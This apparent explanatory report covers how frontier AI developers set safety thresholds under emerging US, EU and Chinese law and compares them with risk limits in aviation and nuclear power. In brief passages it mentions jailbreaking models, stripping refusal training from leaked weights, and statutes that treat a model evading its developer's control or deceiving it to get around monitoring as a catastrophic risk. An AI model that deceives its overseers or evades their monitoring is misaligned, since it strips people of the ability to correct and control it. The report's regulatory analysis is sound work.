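# Setting quantitative safety thresholds for frontier AI developers while norms are still forming

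## What a safety threshold is and why there is no agreed number

A safety threshold is a value set in advance that, when crossed, requires someone to act. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. When a model crosses one of these thresholds, its developer has to add safeguards, withhold the release or stop training. Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model fails a test.

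Some older industries have established numerical safety thresholds. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be at most one in a billion per flight-hour, a figure cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article on an expert session at the Paris AI summit of early 2025. Frontier AI has no such figure. Companies and governments broadly agree that there should be thresholds, but they have not agreed on what to measure or how to justify a particular value.

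### Risk and the four kinds of threshold

Risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave this definition to the 166 experts it polled in autumn 2024. Multiplying likelihood by severity and keeping only the product loses information. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of one that kills 100,000 both come to one expected death a year, but many people would not treat them as equally bad. A limit on risk should therefore state both the probability and the size of the harm, along with the period and whether it covers one model or everything the company runs.

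Developers and lawmakers use four kinds of threshold, and they are good for different jobs.

A compute threshold is based on the number of floating-point operations (single calculations) used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ of them. Training compute is easy to measure and outsiders can check it, but it is a rough proxy for danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, points out that better algorithms may yield a high-risk system from less compute, while some very large models have only benign abilities. The Forum recommends using compute thresholds as an initial filter to identify models that need closer examination. In the public consultation that ran alongside the expert survey, 26 of the 45 participants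 similarly wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds of threshold.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, shown by tests, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards making a known biological or chemical threat. Capability thresholds have become the most common kind in safety frameworks, largely because developers and governments can test for such abilities before a release. They work best as triggers for decisions, but they leave out circumstances such as who can use the model. The same ability carries a different risk when only ten vetted laboratories can use a model than when anybody can download its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

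A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. To invent a figure, a developer might promise that the yearly probability of its models contributing to an event that kills 1,000 people will stay below one in 10,000. Only this kind of threshold refers directly to what people care about, so it is the natural basis for justifying where a capability threshold sits. It is also the hardest to check. Aviation regulators can draw on accident records and well-understood ways of failing, whereas frontier AI has little history and may fail in ways nobody has seen. For now, it seems sensible to use a risk threshold to set the capability threshold, and then to base day-to-day decisions on the capability threshold. Schuett and colleagues found that private-sector respondents were on average neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08 on a scale from −2 to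 2), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.70). The private-sector group was only about a fifth of the sample, so the size of the gap is a rough estimate.

Finally, a safeguard threshold is a required level of protection. A developer might require that a model answer no more than one in 1,000 dangerous requests when skilled testers try to trick it (again an invented figure). The developer can then judge whether its response to a dangerous capability is good enough. Without such a threshold, even a weak filter can satisfy a promise to "add safeguards".

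Documents use different vocabulary, which causes confusion. The survey included adequate safeguards in its definition of a capability threshold, and used "red line" for an ability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Neither definition is universally accepted, according to the survey.

### If-then commitments

Capability and safeguard thresholds usually appear together, in what is called an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it through an extended example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

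In the example, the "tripwire" capability is advising a malicious person interactively, well enough that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must store it where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both requirements are necessary because users can "jailbreak" a model, using certain patterns of dialogue to get it to break its own rules, and anyone who holds the weights can undo its training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet the requirements should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs.

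People who disagree about whether dangerous models are close can still sign up to this commitment. A sceptic who thinks the tripwire is decades away expects to give up little by making it. But a developer who adopts it has to define "substantial chance", "reliably fail" and "highly unlikely" in measurable terms. One reader could take "substantial" to mean 10% and another 50%, and they would then disagree about whether a given model may go on sale.

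### How thresholds entered practice

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. A month later, ahead of the first international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It describes companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being ready to pause if those safeguards are missing.

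On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the main public promise to set safety thresholds. The UK government announced the signing in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments are voluntary. According to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Before the Paris summit, it would publish a safety framework with its thresholds, an explanation of how it chose them, and examples of intolerable situations. It also promised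 not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold.

The signatories did not agree on what counts as "intolerable". A closing note in the text lets each company define its thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, implemented safeguards, deployment setting or other factors, as long as someone can assess whether a model has breached them. This freedom probably made it possible for sixteen such different companies to sign, but it also meant that two signatories could both meet the commitments with thresholds that nobody can compare.

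The next day, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds, with proposals due for discussion in Paris, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. At Paris, the experts in the OECD session still listed measurement and coordination among their open questions. In late November 2026, the heads of OpenAI proposed that the industry adopt common capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. One of the measures they suggested was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI called its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Like compute, perplexity would track general ability and not any particular harm, so on its own it looks better suited to filtering models than to judging them.

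### What "norms still forming" means in practice

There are few developers to learn from. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the sixteen, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies. These policies differ in whether they use numbers. xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave room for judgement while the science is still developing. The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a weapon-maker with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. California's statute and the EU's code of practice both require thresholds but let the developer choose the value.

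The track record is also short and sobering. In announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability levels fixed in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models arrived before the results. The company had switched on its stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence of high risk despite a well-resourced randomised trial, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewriting of the policy, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would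 visibly cross.

His experience is a strong reason to doubt that a threshold will persuade the rest of the world that danger has arrived, but a weaker reason for a developer to do without one. A threshold has to specify whether it is triggered when the developer can no longer show that the risk is low or when it can show that the risk is high. In this case, the first came at least nine months before the second.

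Safety rules also become outdated quickly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after its model Astra had neared the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability. The following month, the company published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the guidelines as initial, and the company expects them to change and has not yet codified them.

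Some of the disagreement would remain even with better data, because how safe is safe enough is a question of values. Participants in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned that a precise probability can hide this. Others at the session objected to the claim that AI is too new for numbers, since nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss them. That seems a fair reply on novelty, but it does less to address another difficulty raised at the session, that frontier models are general-purpose and, unlike reactors, can be put to any use people think of.

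Experts are lukewarm about numerical thresholds. Of the 98 statements that Schuett and colleagues tested in their survey, the one that drew the highest share of neutral answers (32.2%) was that thresholds should be quantitative or at least expressed as numerical ranges. The statement with the strongest support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. These results are in tension because a verbal threshold is usually harder to verify than a numerical one. The survey is two years old, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

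### Who sets a threshold and who judges it

The same respondents firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone. But developers choose most of the values today, and several other parties have to rely on those values.

Inside the company, the decision may go up to the board. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review safety determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A board needs a threshold that settles the question before a launch date makes delay expensive, and that the people with most to lose cannot reinterpret. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports that one reason Anthropic gave for changing its policy was that it had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because a crossing would have triggered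 very costly safeguards or even a pause.

A regulator needs to be able to check a company's threshold from outside, enforce it, and preferably compare it with other companies' thresholds. An auditor needs a written criterion and enough access to test it. Anthropic now provides, in certain circumstances, for external reviewers to see its risk reports with few or no redactions. But access does not help much if the criterion is vague. An auditor can confirm that a model answered three dangerous requests out of 1,000. If the standard is that the company has "sufficiently" reduced a risk, the auditor can confirm only that someone senior judged the reduction sufficient.

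An insurer needs a probability and a size of loss to price a policy, so a capability threshold described in words is of little use to it without a risk estimate. An investor will want to know what could delay a product and how much the safeguards cost, which can be considerable. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

### The order of the work

Setting a threshold is easier in a certain order, because each step supplies something the next one needs. The developer begins with the legal minimum in every jurisdiction where it trains or releases models, since its threshold must at least meet that. It then chooses how much risk is tolerable, which is mainly a value judgement. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so the developer has to derive from it a test that a model can pass or fail. Comparison with other developers is most useful after this, as a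 check on the result, because a company that starts from its peers' numbers also adopts their guesses. The developer then measures the model, allowing for measurement error. Before relying on the result, it should look for ways that people working to a deadline could satisfy the test without making the model safer. Finally, it writes down the threshold, the reasons for it, and the conditions under which it will revise it.

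## Finding the legal minimum in each jurisdiction

Only a small part of each frontier AI statute affects a developer's threshold, and three questions are enough to find it: whether the developer must have a threshold, whether the law fixes its value, and exactly what the authorities can penalise. The third question needs the closest reading, because a law can require a threshold without penalising a developer for setting a lax one.

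### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and the laws share most of their wording. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states.

California's law, SB 53, came first, in September 2025. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including "defining and assessing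 thresholds" for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

The statute seems to require a threshold, since its wording makes little sense without one, but the developer chooses the value. The statute allows several tiers without requiring them, and doesn't specify whether to express them as test scores, probabilities or verbal descriptions.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. None of these grounds covers setting a lenient threshold. A company that published a biological threshold so lenient that no model is likely to reach it for decades, and then followed its framework faithfully, would appear to have complied. The attorney general's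 best argument would probably be that the company misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, but the statute exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A developer can also loosen its threshold later, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers have some duties too, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic information about each new model, but the penalty provision applies only to large developers.

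New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law. It adopted the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

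New York and California still differ in small ways, some of which affect how a developer should write its threshold. The amended text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" thresholds, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A page of general principles might therefore satisfy California but not New York. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so the state's minimum could rise without a new statute.

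Illinois also requires an audit under SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. Some duties, including filing a disclosure statement with the state, begin on 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and the audit become compulsory only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The engrossed bill (a version printed before final passage), *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how the audit works. Each year, a large developer must hire a third party in which it has no financial interest, and may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

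The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the threshold in it was sensible. The audit should still have some effect on the threshold a developer sets, because an outsider with access to the test results can see whether a model crossed a numerical threshold and whether the developer then applied the promised safeguards. Penalties match New York's, and skipping the audit is a violation.

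Two California bills introduced in 2025 bear on who verifies a developer's safety threshold, but neither, as introduced, contained a value for one. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify models, and that certified developers get some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct.

### What the 50-person and $1 billion figures mean

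All three state laws contain numbers that look like a risk threshold. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways, which are giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

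These figures determine which dangers the safety framework has to address. They define how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but they don't limit how likely one may be. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a 1% or a 20% yearly chance of 60 deaths, and a developer could not tell from the statute whether either was acceptable.

Harms below these figures can still be unlawful. If a model helps someone kill 40 people, the harm falls below the line, but the developer may still be sued for negligence, because each of the three laws adds to a developer's duties under other law and leaves existing rights and remedies intact. The statutes also require developers to report some incidents that cause much less harm. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured, it must report a critical safety incident. It must also report a model that deceives it to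 get around its monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

Using the figures as a company's own risk threshold would leave several gaps. The definition covers only single incidents, so ten separate attacks that each cost $900 million would all fall below the threshold, although together they cost $9 billion. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they used the statutory figures as a benchmark for cyber risk. Their model estimates harm over a year, and they warn that this is not directly comparable to harm from a single incident. The California and New York laws require a developer to describe how it applies mitigations and then do what it has described. This is looser than a requirement to mitigate catastrophic risks, which is how the paper describes the laws.

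The definition also leaves out attacks that people direct. If a criminal gang guides a model step by step through a $2 billion cyberattack, the "no meaningful human oversight" condition would seem to exclude the attack. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber capability is broader because it includes automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, whether or not a person directs the model.

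Another exclusion affects the baseline for marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. The laws exclude information that people can already get in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount what is in textbooks or on ordinary websites, but not an answer merely because a competitor's model would also give it. A developer whose internal baseline includes what other AI models already offer would need a separate, stricter calculation for these laws.

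### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The requirement for a capability threshold comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 itself does not mention one. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, and those that do not must show compliance in another adequate way.

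Signatories must set risk acceptance criteria, the rules by which they decide whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable. These criteria must include measurable risk tiers for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define the tiers by model capabilities, though they can add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. Otherwise the framework would provide no further warning as the model improved.

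The developer must also apply a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the level it believes to be dangerous. Suppose a company thinks a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a test. If its testers might be underestimating the model by 5 points, and better tools could add 10 points after release, the company should act at 45%. The Code does not set the size of the margin, but it lists what the margin must cover, including future gains in capability, weaknesses in the tests, and the chance that people get around the safeguards. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable after applying the margin.

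The Code also sets a moving standard for the tests. Model evaluations must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond existing best practice. A method that met this standard in 2025 may fail it in 2027, even if the wording stays the same. A developer that copies its rivals' usual test could also fall short, because that test may only match existing best practice.

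A developer can do less testing on a model similar to one it has already judged safe if the new model scores no higher than a suitable reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, brings no materially different risk scenarios, and has no known differences likely to raise the risk. This saves effort on minor updates, but developers should be careful, because a quick benchmark may miss a new ability it wasn't designed to detect.

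Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require further safeguards, restrict a model's availability or order its recall. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

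Authorities differ in what they can punish as well as in how much. In the three American states, a developer mainly risks penalties for breaking its own rules. Article 55 requires a developer to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so the Commission can in principle object to a threshold for being too lax. It is hard to judge how readily the Commission will do so, because its power to fine is only a few months old.

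### China

China is the exception in setting numerical pass marks. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require some providers of public services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document with pass marks for such assessments. At least 90% of a model's answers must be acceptable when assessors test it on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse.

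These are safeguard thresholds, as described in the previous section, and outsiders can easily check them. But they mostly concern unlawful or politically sensitive content, discrimination and similar harms, and a developer should not borrow them for catastrophic risks. A model with a 95% refusal rate may still answer one in 20 forbidden questions, which is far too many if the questions are about making a pathogen. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* of 2025 gives guidance on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but it is not binding. Providers that break the *Interim Measures* face penalties under China's cybersecurity, data and other laws, and regulators can order them to suspend the service.

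### Whether federal law displaces the state laws

At the start of December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the three state laws, though Congress had tried several times. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A presidential order of December 2025 directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws they considered onerous, which puts pressure on states but leaves their statutes in force.

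The most serious current attempt at a federal law began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it used the states' thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The draft would require large developers to publish a safety framework and have licensed auditors check their compliance every six months. Penalties would reach up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws on how companies build models.

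The draft later became 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan's office said the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But by 1 December she was reworking the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Trahan's version may matter more than the one introduced in July.

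For a developer choosing a threshold now, this uncertainty matters less than it seems. The June draft also required large developers to identify thresholds, so a similar federal law would change the deadlines, audits and penalties more than the basic duty. The state laws also allow for a partial move to federal rules, since each lets state officials accept an equivalent federal system for incident reports. A company that waited for Congress would have no compliant framework in the meantime.

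Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, promising internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord is voluntary and creates no enforceable duty, so it does not change the legal minimum.

### Negligence and broken promises

A company that complies with every statute can still lose a lawsuit. In the United States and other common-law countries, someone who suffers harm can sue for negligence, which broadly means that the defendant caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive.

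The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tugboat companies did not supply them at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway, because suitable radios were cheap and available. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful precaution, so courts "must in the end say what is required".

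The comparison with AI is imperfect because a court could see that radios worked, while experts still disagree about which tests of a model predict harm. Causation may also be hard to prove when a criminal has used the model, and New York's law expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Still, matching competitors' thresholds may not protect a developer. It should look for inexpensive tests or safeguards that its competitors have neglected, since those are the closest equivalent to the missing radios.

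Complying with a statute, like following custom, helps the defence, but a court can still find that reasonable care required more. The state laws also preserve other duties, which supports the same conclusion, although New York's act and the Illinois bill do not themselves give injured people a right to sue for a violation.

Publishing a stricter target creates its own legal risk. Suppose a developer promises that its model will answer no more than one in 1,000 dangerous requests, but releases it after tests show three in 1,000. In California, the developer has failed to comply with its framework, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million. The good-faith exemption covers misleading statements, not this failure. If the company also advertised the promised level of safety, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. An injured person could cite the target as evidence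 of what the company thought reasonable, and might argue that others had relied on the promise. Courts often admit a company's internal rules as evidence without treating them as the legal standard, partly because treating them that way would punish firms for aiming higher than the law requires.

This gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise little. But after an accident, a company without a target would still have to explain why it had released the model, and it would have less evidence that it had considered the danger beforehand. A better response is to promise only what the company can test and intends to do, and to specify in advance what happens if a result is uncertain.

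### Finding the strictest rule for each duty

The table gives the position in December 2026. The federal row describes a proposal, so it does not count towards the minimum.

| Jurisdiction | Main duty concerning thresholds | Value fixed by law? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and mitigate systemic risk; Code signatories also set measurable risk tiers with a safety margin | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
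| California | Publish and follow a framework that describes thresholds | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | As California, but "in detail" | No | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As California, with a yearly independent audit | No | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| China | Security assessment for some public services | Yes, for content: 90% acceptable answers, 95% refusals | Penalties under other laws; suspension of service |
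| US federal draft of June 2026 (not law) | Framework with thresholds; audits every six months | No | $1 million per violation per day |

No single row in the table is strictest in every respect, so a developer active in several places has to compare the laws duty by duty. For each duty, the developer should check separately what triggers it, how soon the company must act, and what the company must produce, because the strictest requirements may come from different laws.

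Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has signed the EU Code. It has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it in the EU and throughout the United States. Its threshold should follow the Code, which requires measurable tiers and a safety margin, and its framework should explain the threshold in the detail that New York requires. If the company changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version under the state laws, but only five business days to send it to the EU's AI Office under the Code. The company could wait until 2028 for the yearly audit that Illinois requires, but a trial audit in 2027 would show whether an outsider can apply the threshold as written.

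Incident reports need more care because the deadlines run from different moments. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. All three states require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and longer for most other incidents. The company could therefore count from when it has reason to believe an incident has occurred, report imminent risks of death or serious injury within 24 hours and serious infrastructure disruption within two days, and use 72 hours as its general limit. It would still need to check each law's definition of an incident, since the EU's "serious incident" covers some harms that the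 states' "critical safety incident" does not.

The comparison changes with the size of the model and the company. If the same developer trained a second model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU rules would apply to it but the American state rules on frontier models would not. A company with $100 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations would be exempt from the states' framework and audit duties, but the EU has no such revenue test. In the United States, models that a company uses only internally can also create reporting duties. A large developer must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

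## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

Because the law leaves the value of a threshold to the developer, the company has to decide how likely a disaster may be before it must act. Regulators in older industries have made similar decisions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), whose paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* shares its title with the OECD article, found that these regulators mainly look at the risks people already accept, copy limits from other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. The resulting limits are easy to misread because they use different units.

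### Limits in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and transport

European aviation guidance uses an average limit of one in a billion per flight-hour to define "extremely improbable", according to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an advisory circular on aircraft design, applies the same term to catastrophic failures. The limit covers each type of failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the overall aim as less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours from all of an aircraft's systems. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so they divide the overall aim by 100 to get the limit for each. If the world's airlines flew 50 million hours a year, the overall aim would allow up to five such accidents a year.

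Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two limits for the yearly risk that accidents at a nuclear site will kill a particular person outside it. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and a lower limit of 1 in a million. These are risks to an individual, although Koessler and colleagues give them "per plant-year". ONR normally considers a hypothetical person with high exposure, such as someone living on the site boundary.

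A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit how many people one accident can kill. If 10,000 people each faced a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, one would die each year on average. That average could come from single deaths or from one accident every 10,000 years that killed all 10,000. ONR therefore has separate limits of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

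The FAA currently limits the expected number of public casualties from a commercial rocket launch to 1 in 10,000 (*Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries*, 2016). If every launch carried exactly this much risk, there would be one casualty per 10,000 launches on average.

Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

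| Activity | Upper limit | Lower limit | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | None | Each catastrophic failure condition |
| UK nuclear site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year | Death of one person off the site |
| UK nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year | Accidents that kill 100 or more people |
| US rocket launch | 1 in 10,000 per launch | None | Expected casualties among the public |
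| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year | An event that kills 1,000 people |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year | An event that kills 1,000 people |

### How well the three methods work for AI

The first method is to infer a tolerable risk from what people do. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considered the risks of common activities such as driving when it drew up its nuclear limits. The inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station had recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and the resulting document, HSE (1992), includes an appendix comparing risks. American regulators compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity.

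The risk people tolerate from driving is a poor guide to how much they should tolerate from AI, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help may never have used AI. Comparing a new technology with the one it replaces, as the Americans did, seems fairer, but general-purpose models have no single predecessor.

The second method, copying, is the most common. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. This is strict for a factory, where only the people nearby face much risk, but a frontier model could affect people anywhere. If all 8 billion people faced that risk from AI, about 8,000 would die each year on average. A developer should therefore copy limits for large accidents rather than individuals. But regulators' limits for an event that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor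 of 100,000, so the answer depends largely on which regulator the developer copies.

Copied limits can also go out of date. The FAA originally took its launch limits from the US Air Force, which relaxed its own in 2010 after more than 5,000 launches, and the FAA followed six years later. Those launches are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each of the 5,000 had posed the greatest risk the old limits allowed, 90 expected casualties per million launches, the total would have been only 0.45 expected casualties, so a record without casualties would still have been likely. When the FAA refused to relax its limit for individuals, it similarly argued that a few thousand launches were too few to justify a change. A few years of frontier AI without a catastrophe provide even less evidence about whether the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

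A developer that applied ONR's nuclear accident limits to misuse such as bioterrorism would also be using them for a purpose that ONR avoids. ONR does not use its numerical framework for security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans deliberately in ways that cannot be estimated numerically. It relies instead on qualitative judgements about threats and vulnerable targets. The developer could partly avoid this problem by setting a limit on the chance that an attack succeeds if a competent group attempts one, and separately stating how many attempts it assumes.

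The third method, cost-benefit analysis, is rarer. Maritime regulators have used it by dividing aviation's revenue, as a proxy for its benefit, by the number of deaths it causes, then applying the same ratio to shipping. In a hypothetical example, an industry that earns $800 billion a year and causes 400 deaths has a ratio of $2 billion per death. Under that ratio, the tolerable limit for an AI developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would be 25 deaths a year. If its revenue doubled, the limit would rise to 50.

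Few people would accept that a company may kill more people because it has raised its prices. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue also leaves out many benefits, such as scientific advances. They think cost-benefit analysis may still be necessary because AI may bring benefits unlike those of any other industry. It seems most useful for deciding how much more to spend on safety once a company has set an upper limit on risk in another way. British law has a well-developed version of this approach.

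### ALARP and the two-limit scheme

The upper and lower limits in the table divide risk into three regions. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable except in unusual circumstances. Risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable, and the regulator has little reason to spend time on it. Risk between the limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ONR distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk live with it to gain some benefit, but expect someone to keep it under review and reduce it further when possible.

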